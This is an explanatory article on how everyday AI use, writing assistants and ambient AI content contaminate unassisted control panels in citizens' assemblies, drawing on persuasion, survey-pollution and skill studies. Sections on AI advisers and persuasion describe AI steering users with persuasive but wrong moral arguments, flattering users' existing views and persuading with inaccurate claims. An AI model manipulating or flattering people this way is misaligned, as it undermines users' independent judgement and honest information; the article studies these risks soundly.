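# Contamination of AI-Free Deliberative Panels by Everyday AI Exposure

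## Why anyone would want an AI-free panel, and how AI reaches it

A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who learn about a public question, discuss it and reach recommendations. The best-known kind is the citizens' assembly, which typically brings together between 99 and 150 people over several weekends. As chatbots have improved, researchers and practitioners have suggested giving such panels AI advisers. A related idea is to keep a second panel that works without AI and compare the two. But people now encounter AI in many ways, and members of the second panel may have taken in a good deal of AI output before their first meeting.

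Organisers begin with sortition, or selection by lot, usually with quotas. They invite a large random sample of the public, then draw the panel from those who accept so that it resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members read a briefing, then hear experts and campaigners and put questions to them. Most of the talking happens in small groups, where a facilitator tries to keep the loudest member from taking over. Finally, the members vote or agree on a text, and the organisers pass the result to whoever commissioned the panel.

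One variant, the deliberative poll, also measures how deliberation changes members' opinions. James Fishkin of Stanford developed it in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 of them in 50 countries. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt describe how members rate a list of proposals from 0 to 10 before the briefing and again after the discussion.

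### Deciding slowly

Part of the case for an AI-free panel comes from an ambitious idea about how humanity should make its largest decisions. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a three-phase strategy, which *What is existential security?* quotes and discusses. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction or irrecoverable collapse to a low level and keep it there. It would then hold a "Long Reflection" on what is worth doing with the future, and only afterwards do it. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, also titled *The Precipice*, Ord said that the present task is to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst, and that nobody needs to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now.

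William MacAskill, another philosopher, had described the middle phase two years earlier, in interviews that MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He argued that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, so people today probably hold some views that their descendants will find just as abominable. He also argued that a civilisation that may last for billions of years has time to stop and check. He imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is of value before they did much to settle other stars. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists very different durations, with "centuries (or more)" from Ord and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in a different interview.

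Both men have since loosened the proposal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, a society on track for a very good future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he never meant the proposal as an exact plan. *For A Deep Reflection* also argues for a much shorter pause. If AI can do intellectual work cheaply and in great quantity, a few years of assisted reflection might achieve more than a thousand years of unassisted reflection.

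There are serious objections to pausing at all. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group that had come to like it could prolong it forever. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* adds that every step of reasoning can go wrong, so a long chain of argument that isn't checked against the world is dangerous. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA excerpts, doubts that a calm period of careful thought is even the most likely outcome. These objections count against a global moratorium lasting centuries, but they are much weaker against the panels here, which only require a few hundred people to think hard before one particular irreversible step.

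AI's role in the thinking matters more for the panels. MacAskill thought it reckless to tell an obedient AI to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI systems that do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people keep the judgement about right and wrong, or hand it over only gradually. This division of labour assumes that people who listen to an AI's arguments still make up their own minds.

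### How an adviser could steer

That assumption is weakest in the field where MacAskill wanted the help. Developers can check a model's arithmetic against the right answer, but moral arguments have no agreed answer to check against. Developers can still easily ask people whether a moral argument convinced them. A model trained on their replies will become more convincing, but its arguments won't necessarily become more correct.

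An AI adviser could mislead its user without anyone intending it. Even if it is sincerely trying to find out what the user most deeply values, it may do so by trying one consideration after another and pursuing whichever ones get a strong response. People form their moral judgement in familiar situations, and it may give more or less arbitrary answers far outside them. Image classifiers have a similar weakness, since a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture can make them mislabel it. A patient search through moral considerations could likewise find arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

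Companies, governments and political movements might also steer people on purpose, and they would have an advantage over anyone trying to stop them. They can measure success by checking whether people accepted the conclusion, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and the two can look much the same in a transcript.

In a passage that opens Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, imagines AI that lets anyone enter a conclusion and an audience and receive the most convincing arguments for it. People could then not join any discussion, online or offline, "without risking their object-level values being hijacked". That was speculation, but some of the necessary capabilities exist. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out in *Can AI persuade us?* that current chatbots reply in real time and adapt to cues in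 the conversation, which a leaflet or an advertisement cannot do.

People have some defences against persuasion. The evidence that mass media can shift people's views at will is mixed, and natural selection would have worked against people who believed whatever strangers told them. Careful reasoning also gives people some protection from their gut reactions, and vice versa. But these defences work best in short encounters with someone the listener distrusts. A panel member who consults the same AI adviser for weeks, and finds it right on every point he or she can check, may give its view on a moral question as much weight as a trusted friend's.

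### Two panels on claims in space

The standard example of a decision that deserves a long reflection is whether to spread to the stars. A smaller, related question is whether the world should wait fifty years before allowing irreversible claims on resources in space, such as permanent title to an asteroid's metals or to ice on the Moon. Waiting and making irreversible claims both have drawbacks, and people cannot decide how to weigh them from the facts alone.

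In a hypothetical trial, organisers draw 200 members of the public by sortition and use a second lottery to split them into two panels of 100. Both panels meet over the same four weekends, in groups of ten, with the same briefing booklet and the same experts. Each member rates the postponement from 0 to 10 at the start and at the end, and then votes. Members of the assisted panel can consult an AI adviser throughout, while members of the unassisted panel agree not to use AI for the panel's work. The panels have no contact with each other.

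Suppose (the figures are invented) that 40 of the 100 members of the assisted panel favour postponement at the start and 70 favour it at the end. The adviser may have helped 30 people see considerations they had missed, or it may have persuaded them with bad arguments. The before-and-after figures fit both explanations equally well. The members cannot tell which is right by introspection either, because being persuaded by a bad argument feels much like understanding a good one.

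The unassisted panel supplies the missing comparison. If it also starts at 40 and ends at 68, the adviser probably made little difference to the result. If it ends at 45, the panel with the adviser finished 23 votes higher. That gap doesn't prove steering, because the adviser may simply have explained things better than the booklet did, but it is a reason to read the transcripts. Small gaps mean very little, because with 100 people in each panel, chance alone will often produce a difference of ten votes, and differences of up to about 14 are within the usual margin of error. The true margin is wider, because people in the same group influence one another.

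The design is that of a controlled medical trial, in which people who receive the new drug form the treatment arm and those who do not form the control arm. The lottery makes the two arms alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, is due to the drug. In the example, the adviser corresponds to the drug and the unassisted panel is the control arm.

Kroner Dale and colleagues have built something close to this comparison from existing data. Their standard for healthy influence was the opinion changes in four nationally representative deliberative polls, with 2,460 participants in all. They randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans either to discuss one of the same topics with one of six leading AI models or to chat with an AI about travel, as a control. The people who discussed policy tended to shift in the same direction as the poll participants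 had, and the travel group showed no such pattern. This is only partly reassuring, because deliberation in the polls on US policy had narrowed the spread of opinion and the distance between partisans, and the AI conversations did neither. The researchers also concede that a model could move people in the right direction by bad means, such as faulty or one-sided arguments.

Their method depends on polls that reflect human deliberation, and they say it will need a continual supply of new ones. The participants in each new poll will have lived with AI for longer than those in the last. If AI has already shaped the polls, a match between the polls and the AI conversations is no longer evidence that the AI is harmless. A commenter in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* makes the more general point that as people and AI systems grow together, it becomes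 harder to work out what people would have valued if the AI had never existed. The same commenter notes that one ethical system's corruption is another's improvement, so even with a perfect baseline, someone would still have to judge whether a change in values was good or bad.

Strictly, an AI-free panel would be that baseline: a group in which AI has shaped neither the members' views nor their materials. An unassisted panel is an attempt to approximate this ideal, and contamination is any AI influence that spoils the attempt. Trial researchers use the word when people in the control arm get the treatment, which makes the two arms more alike and shrinks the difference between them. AI can also move both panels together. Suppose the booklet on space claims comes from an AI draft that leans towards postponement, and votes for postponement rise from 40 to 60 in both panels. The organisers would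 see no gap and conclude that the adviser was harmless. They might well be right about the adviser, but they would have missed AI's influence on all 200 people.

### Five ways in

The most obvious route is AI use during the panel's work. A member of the unassisted panel might go home on Saturday evening unsure what a "claim" on an asteroid amounts to and ask a chatbot, or have it polish a question for Sunday's expert. Asking for an explanation may change what the member believes, while polishing a question may affect only its wording. Either way, the control group has been partly exposed to AI.

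A rule against this does not prevent carry-over, the effect of earlier AI use that persists after the use stops. A member who has discussed moral and political questions with a chatbot for two years arrives with the resulting opinions, and perhaps also a habit of framing problems as the chatbot does. Organisers could ask for a washout period, a stretch without AI before the panel begins. That might weaken the habit, but it seems unlikely to undo convictions. The only members certain to have no carry-over are abstainers, people who never use AI chatbots, and they are not a cross-section of the public.

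AI can also reach a panel through the organisers' materials and staff. Practitioners already discuss using language models to simplify briefings, suggest questions for experts, summarise discussions and draft statements that everyone can sign. An expert witness may have prepared testimony with a chatbot's help and not thought to mention it. This route exposes everyone in the room at once, even if every member avoids AI. Where the two panels share a booklet, it is also the most likely source of the hidden joint shift from 40 to 60.

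Outside the meeting room, a member who has never opened a chatbot still reads news articles and web pages that AI may have written, and sees the summaries that search engines place above their results. This is ambient exposure, meaning AI influence without direct use. The space question is probably more open to it than most, because few people have firm views on who should own an asteroid, and whatever they happened to read last month may be most of what they know. Members would avoid this exposure while in total seclusion, but they would also be cut off from other people and from events, which are part of how anyone's moral views mature.

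Finally, members influence one another. Suppose 10 of the 100 people on the unassisted panel quietly use AI between sessions. If the organisers form groups of ten at random, about two in three groups will contain at least one of these users. If they reshuffle the groups each weekend, then after four weekends, on average, fewer than 2 of the other 90 members will never have sat with one. Members won't necessarily adopt the opinions of the people they sit with, and an argument may lose much of its force when a neighbour retells it from memory. But the organisers use small groups to help good arguments spread, and arguments from a chatbot will spread the same way.

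## Members who use AI during the panel's work

The ten quiet users in the last example are fictional, but organisers who ask people to work without AI should expect a few of them to use it anyway. One member might break the rule on purpose to get a better argument for Sunday, just as some jurors have deliberately broken a judge's rules. Another, who has taken every small question to a chatbot for two years, might type "can a company own an asteroid" out of habit before he remembers what he agreed to. Others will break the rule without ever knowing it, because search engines, phones and word processors now include AI that they never asked for.

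Some people also use AI knowingly and don't see the harm. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, warns that participants often have AI write or improve their answers without realising that this undermines the data. A panel member who lets a chatbot tidy up her notes may see no harm in it either, since the opinions in them are still hers.

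### "No chatbots" and "no AI"

What counts as a breach depends on the wording of the rule. A "no chatbots" rule allows a member to type the asteroid question into a search engine and read the AI-written answer above the results. In everyday life that answer would count as ambient exposure, but here he sought help with the panel's work, and what he got is hardly different from a chatbot's reply. A word processor that offers to rewrite his notes, or a browser with a built-in assistant, raises the same problem.

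A "no AI" rule is too broad. Machine learning ranks search results, filters spam and corrects spelling, so hardly anyone with a phone could obey the rule literally, and members would have to decide for themselves which parts were meant seriously. The rule would also ban machine translation, which would be hardest on members who speak the panel's language as a second language.

A rule for panel members would probably be better if it described what the AI does instead of naming products. It could bar AI-written answers, summaries and rewording on the panel's topic, wherever they appear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule. Participants in its control arm could search the web, including Google and Reddit, but could not use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The researchers blocked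 the AI overviews in search results and classed Reddit's AI answer tool with the chatbots.

### When researchers ask for unaided answers

Most of the evidence on how often people use AI when researchers want their own answers comes from online surveys, which platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) pay people small sums to complete. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI.

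Researchers suspected 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7%) of using AI on the same five-minute survey. Another 50 people on Prolific first saw a page that asked for the real opinions of real people and had to agree to answer without AI. None of them were suspected of using it. This is encouraging, but the drop from four to none could easily be chance. A version of the survey that was twice as long and didn't include this request produced only one suspect in 50.

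Other estimates vary almost as much. Xu and Malkin cite an online survey in which 34% of participants said they had used AI, and an estimate that between 33% and 46% of MTurk workers used it on a summarising task. The estimate from the setting most like a panel is roughly 21% of focus group participants, but it is based on how closely their text resembled a chatbot's. Asking people not to use AI does seem to help, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used an LLM after the researchers had explicitly asked them not to.

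These figures also leave out some AI use that would matter to a panel. Xu and Malkin counted only people who had AI help write an answer, not those who asked a chatbot what a question meant. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) points out that consulting AI can shape how a person arrives at an answer, even though the answer still looks like an ordinary human response.

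The drone survey gives some idea of how AI changed people's answers. When asked how operators should handle their data, suspected AI users covered a median of four themes, compared with one for other respondents, but the suspected users' answers were more alike. The other respondents were nearly three times as likely to want their data deleted. A similar pattern on the unassisted panel would make members look better informed and more alike than they are, and hide some of what they want.

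### Three kinds of LLM pollution

Rilla and colleagues call the involvement of LLMs in tasks meant to measure human responses "LLM pollution". Their 2026 analysis in *Nature Communications* divides it into three kinds.

- Partial mediation: a person uses an LLM for part of the task, such as translating instructions, finding ideas or improving the wording. The researcher then takes a mixture of human and AI work for human work.
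- Full delegation: an AI agent, a program that can operate a browser by itself, completes the whole study. The person may do nothing except start it.
- Spillover: people change their behaviour because of what they expect from AI or have experienced with it, even if no AI is present. They might trust a partner less because they suspect the partner is a chatbot, carry over phrases from earlier AI use, or decide that using AI must be acceptable because everyone does it.

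In this last case, "spillover" means something different from spillover between panel members, where one person's AI-derived argument reaches someone who has used no AI. A panel could have both kinds. If a member makes an unusually polished speech, her neighbours might adopt her argument or dismiss it because they think a chatbot wrote it.

Rilla and colleagues report a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted text, or did both on a page with an open question. Their introduction describes this result as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". Some of the answers were obviously AI-written, but people can also copy a question to look up a word or paste in an answer they drafted elsewhere. Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound. In their own data, 30.7% of responses involved some copying or pasting, which they considered too common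 to be suspicious by itself.

For the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several tests for bots. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and between 0.2% and 2.7% failed each bot test. A few people who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers. So the 45% figure probably greatly overestimates AI use, and the main study's figures probably underestimate it somewhat.

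### The dispute over AI agents

Researchers disagree most about full delegation. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that completes surveys by itself and argued that LLMs are an existential threat to online survey research. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person.

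Sceptics report much lower rates of agent use. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue that agents' ability to complete surveys doesn't show that people use them on a large scale. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company's researchers compared 10 platforms, recruiting 5,200 participants in total. Outside MTurk, they detected agents in at most 1% of responses on each type of platform, and those responses looked more like they came from scripted bots than from LLM agents.

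Prolific has an interest in the answer, and its own staff ran the comparison. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company's detection tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI in a trial and cleared all 124 completed by people, but that doesn't guarantee it would catch agents it hasn't encountered. The higher figures are also uncertain, because people tested in person may be more attentive than people at home, so some of those who failed online could have been careless humans. Even the lowest figure, 6%, is only a few points above the in-person error rate.

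Any estimate may soon be out of date. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test of nine agent set-ups, each of which completed the same survey 40 times. Each set-up failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. Written answers separated the agents from people better than timing or ratings did. The cheapest agents cost nothing to run beyond electricity, so expense may not deter cheats for much longer. The researchers accept that estimates of agent use are still low on most platforms, but consider them a poor guide to the future.

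Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a panel that meets in a room, because a browser agent can't attend in a member's place. An online panel, or one that sets written homework, has more reason to worry. Partial mediation, such as asking a chatbot for help, is possible in both settings, and an agent count of 1% or even zero doesn't measure how many people did this.

### Why detection is hard

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had noticed LLM-written answers. Most of the 44 judged by writing style, and only five had used an automated detector. Detectors are unreliable even on long texts, and most survey answers are short. Style is also becoming a weaker clue as people pick up words that chatbots favour.

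Human judges detect AI use better than one might expect, but not well enough to support an accusation. Xu and Malkin had two researchers rate every response. The raters considered 11 participants genuine even though the copy-and-paste rules or the participants' own admissions had marked them as AI users, and they suspected 6 others whom those rules had cleared. The study had no independent record of who used AI, so nobody knows which judgments were right.

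A test's accuracy can also be misleading. In the same study, frequent switching between browser tabs predicted suspected AI use with 79.9% accuracy, but a rule that never accused anyone would have been right 77% of the time, because 153 of the 199 responses in that analysis weren't under suspicion.

Even a good test for AI use would falsely accuse some panel members. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers on a four-weekend panel secretly use AI, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others (these figures are invented). On average, the test would flag 8 users and 4.5 innocent members, so more than a third of those flagged would have done nothing wrong.

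The same test is more useful for counting users than for identifying them. In a panel of 100, organisers who know the test's error rates can subtract 5 from the number of members it flags and divide by 0.75, the difference between 80% and 5%. With 12.5 members flagged, this gives the correct answer of 10. Chance could easily make the estimate for a single panel six too high or too low, and organisers would first have to measure the error rates on people much like their members.

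### A control arm under supervision

Hong and colleagues tested whether LLMs help novices with laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to work either with LLMs and the internet (77 people) or with the internet alone (76). The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each.

The internet-only arm worked in a separate space, on laptops and phones the researchers supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every LLM tool the researchers knew about. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps to keep participants from getting outside help. Monitoring software recorded which programs and websites they used.

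These controls applied for about 20 hours a week. For the rest of the week, the researchers relied on a rule against using LLMs for help or studying the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, 65 of the 76 participants said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Two said they had used one once, and two occasionally, meaning in no more than a quarter of sessions. Nobody reported frequent use, and data were missing for seven people. Of the 69 who answered, 4 (about 6%) reported using AI. If all seven people with missing data had also used it, the share would be about 14%.

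Hong and colleagues found that excluding the four participants who admitted using AI changed none of their conclusions. This matters because the arms did not differ significantly in how many people completed the main sequence of tasks, and widespread secret AI use in the control arm could have produced the same result. But the breach figures are all self-reported, and participants may be reluctant to admit AI use to the people paying them. The researchers give no count of breaches from the monitoring logs.

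The temptation probably grew as the trial went on. Between weeks two and eight, the internet-only arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped, while participants with LLMs became less convinced. Members of an unassisted panel might likewise overrate what the other panel's adviser can do, especially after a frustrating session.

### What each check misses

A panel could use most of the same checks.

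| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Who picks up a phone or opens a laptop | Evenings, the days between sessions, and anything members looked up before they arrived |
| Logs on the organisers' devices | Which sites and programs members opened | Members' own phones and computers, and AI features the organisers didn't know about |
| Paste and tab-switch records | Text from elsewhere in a written answer, or frequent trips away from the page | Speech, handwriting, and AI advice that a member puts in her own words |
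| Self-report | Use at home, and use for understanding as well as writing | People who lie, forget, or don't know that a tool contains AI |

Supervision is the most effective measure while the panel is in session. Rilla and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have to return to laboratories or other supervised settings when they need tight control. But supervision needs staff and covers only a small part of a panel that meets over four weekends. Taking away members' own devices for the whole period would prevent more AI use, but it would considerably disrupt their ordinary lives. Blocking AI tools on the organisers' laptops also prevents accidental use, so honest members don't have to work out which search results they are allowed to read.

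Paste and tab-switch records are worth keeping if members write their submissions on a computer, but they don't help much with a discussion around a table. Blocking pasting can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used an LLM, and 29.4% of responses were very poor, such as "yes" to an open question. Some of those people may have been using AI to avoid the effort of answering, and blocking pasting didn't make them try harder.

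Self-report is the only check in the table that covers what members do at home, so organisers need it despite its poor record. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific admitted using AI, although the researchers suspected five of them. Organisers could probably get more honest answers by promising no penalty and by asking about particular events. Asking "Did you read a summary at the top of a search page?" will identify people who would sincerely answer no to "Did you use AI?"

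### From paid surveys to a panel in a room

The percentages from online surveys don't apply to panels. The same questions produced suspicion rates of 8% on one platform and 83.7% on another, so organisers have no general rate of AI use to use. The incentives also differ. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the short survey, and an anonymous worker earns more per hour by finishing quickly. A panel member has to stay until Sunday afternoon whatever she writes, and she will have to defend her views to people who know her name.

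People may also behave differently in person. Before their main study, Xu and Malkin ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers and saw none of them browsing other websites, which is common among online participants. But they had told each student whether to use an LLM, so the pilot did not measure how many would have broken a rule when left to themselves. The biology trial is closer to a panel because it had named participants, supervised sessions and unsupervised evenings. Its 6% is a reasonable starting guess for admitted use, though its participants were trying to grow cells rather than deliberate on a public question.

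Some of crowd workers' motives for using AI also apply to panel members. People use LLMs to follow complicated instructions and to express themselves better, and panel members have plenty of reason to do both. A member who left school at sixteen and sits next to a barrister may feel these motives more strongly than a crowd worker does. Self-reports of AI use have the same weaknesses in both settings, and panel members can also use AI accidentally through a search engine.

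Rilla and colleagues warn that reminders and visible checks can make participants think more about AI and suspect others of using it. Members of the unassisted panel are especially prone to this because the organisers have asked them to do without AI. If the organisers repeat the rule every morning and inspect every laptop, members may start listening for signs of a chatbot in each other's speeches instead of considering what the speaker has said.

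## What earlier AI use leaves behind in a person

Even if every member of the unassisted panel obeys the rule against using AI, many will have used it most days for a year or two before the panel began. That use can affect them in at least three ways. They may hold opinions they would not have reached without AI. They may have become worse at working through difficult material alone, or quicker to give up on it. They may also have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary and its way of dividing up a question. Researchers know most about the effect on opinions, because a few teams have followed up with people weeks or months after an AI tried to persuade them. Studies of skill have tracked people only to the end of a single short session, and the evidence on language is hard to interpret.

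### Opinions that look like the result of deliberation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the full results of the comparison in which AI conversations moved people in broadly the same direction as deliberative polls had. The comparison covered 65 policy proposals, on subjects from tax and voting rules to how chatbots should behave. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

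About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US politics and 1.30 on chatbot policy. These averages count moves in both directions, and people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so some of the movement had nothing to do with AI. But the match with the polls is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for the chatbot ones).

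This is good news about the models, but it makes contamination harder to spot. Suppose a member would have rated the postponement of space claims at 4 two years ago, but has since moved to 6 through conversations with a chatbot. A good weekend of human discussion would also have taken her from 4 to 6. She arrives at 6, finds that she has met most of the arguments before, and leaves at 6, so the organisers record no change. They can't distinguish her from a member who reached 6 by reading library books, and her reasons may be good. If many members are like her, the panel will start higher and move less than it otherwise would, and the organisers may conclude that deliberation has little effect on views about this question.

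The spread of opinion might be a better clue to earlier AI use than the average. On the political questions, the spread (standard deviation) of people's ratings fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than a political opponent would. So if panel members arrive with views that are unusually far apart, earlier AI use might be part of the reason. The clue is weak, because the increase in spread was not significantly larger than among people who had chatted about travel instead (p = 0.07), and many other things make opinions diverge.

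The six models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views, although participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This gives little support to the idea that members who use different chatbots would arrive with different biases that partly cancel out across 100 people.

### How long a persuaded person stays persuaded

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) mainly studied what makes AI persuasive, but they also checked whether its effects last. They instructed models to argue for a position on a British political issue and measured how far people's agreement moved compared with a control group. One month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

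Lin, Czarnek and colleagues got a similar result in a 2025 experiment on American voters. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on that experiment, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect was stronger when the chatbot discussed policy than when it discussed a candidate's personality, and stronger still for a Massachusetts ballot measure. A question about claims in space is more like the ballot measure than like a choice between two famous politicians. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ outside an experiment.

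The longest follow-up so far is in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of them rated it once more. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

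Effects on behaviour may fade faster. In a separate experiment, the same researchers had an AI ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised much more than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

On these figures, one old conversation would barely change a panel's average rating. A shift of 1.9 points out of 100 is about 0.2 on the panel's scale of 0 to 10. If members' ratings have a standard deviation of 3 (an invented but plausible figure), the average rating of 100 members has a margin of error of about ±0.6, so a shift of 0.2 would be too small to notice.

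An everyday chatbot conversation probably changes opinions less than one in which researchers have told the model to persuade, and most conversations aren't about politics. But the participants in these experiments had only a few conversations, whereas a regular user may have had thousands.

Some of what persists may also be false. The AI in the 2026 experiments typically made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. A panel member may therefore arrive with a mistaken belief about space law and no memory of where she got it. Organisers can give members a short factual quiz at the start and have the experts correct common errors, but they have no such test for opinions.

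### Opinions picked up while writing

An AI writing assistant can influence a panel member's views even if the member never discusses politics with a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions those people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

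*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in which people who wrote with biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. The subjects included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling them about it afterwards.

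This is discouraging for organisers who hope to deal with carry-over by explaining it to panel members. Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who worked on both studies, told Science News that few people realise a chatbot is pushing them to think a certain way. A panel member could truthfully say she has never asked AI for a political opinion, even though it has been finishing her sentences about politics for two years.

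Still, both studies used deliberately biased assistants. Their surveys followed the writing task, so the results don't show whether the shift would last even a week. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examines how co-writing changes the way people develop ideas, defends using an openly opinionated assistant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see. It also argues that an assistant with no declared opinion still has to offer some framings, examples and arguments rather than others. That seems right, but an ordinary assistant's influence could be much weaker and might vary in direction from day to day.

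### Working without the usual help

Regular users may also find the panel's work harder than if they had never used AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work on a series of problems either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, the assistant was given the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

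| Experiment by Liu and colleagues | Solved, after AI help | Solved, without earlier AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version (307 people analysed) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but participants in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, which left more weak participants in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap in correct answers fell from 16 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

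How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations and 77% for the control group. People who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved the most, at 89%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who ignored it may have been more determined.

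Liu and colleagues describe the results as an erosion of people's abilities, and worry that it could build up over months or years. The data fit about as well with a milder explanation, that the AI group missed some practice without losing any ability they already had. The control group had just spent about ten minutes practising on their own, while many people in the AI group had spent that time copying answers. The AI group may also have been annoyed when the assistant was taken away. The experiment took only about fifteen minutes, so it did not test whether the effect would last until the next day.

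The reading experiment is the most relevant of the three for a panel, because members have to read a long briefing and follow an argument between experts. Someone who normally has a chatbot summarise long documents may give up partway through the briefing. This kind of carry-over would probably make members of the unassisted panel do worse than people who had never used AI, rather than make the panel more like the assisted one. The assisted panel's adviser would then look more useful than it is. If the problem is lack of practice, though, four weekends of reading and arguing may partly fix it.

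Some evidence also suggests that people absorb an AI's biases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. Working with the algorithm made their own judgements more biased. Judging faces flashed on a screen is very different from deliberating about space policy, but panel members also make many quick judgements, such as which speaker sounds reasonable.

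### Words and framings

Chatbots are known to overuse certain words, such as "delve", and people who read a lot of chatbot text may start to use those words in conversation. Written documents are poor evidence of this because a chatbot may have written them, so unscripted speech is better. A linguist could count how often these words, and close synonyms that chatbots don't overuse, appear in podcast recordings from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If "delve" became more common while "explore" did not, chatbots would be a likely cause.

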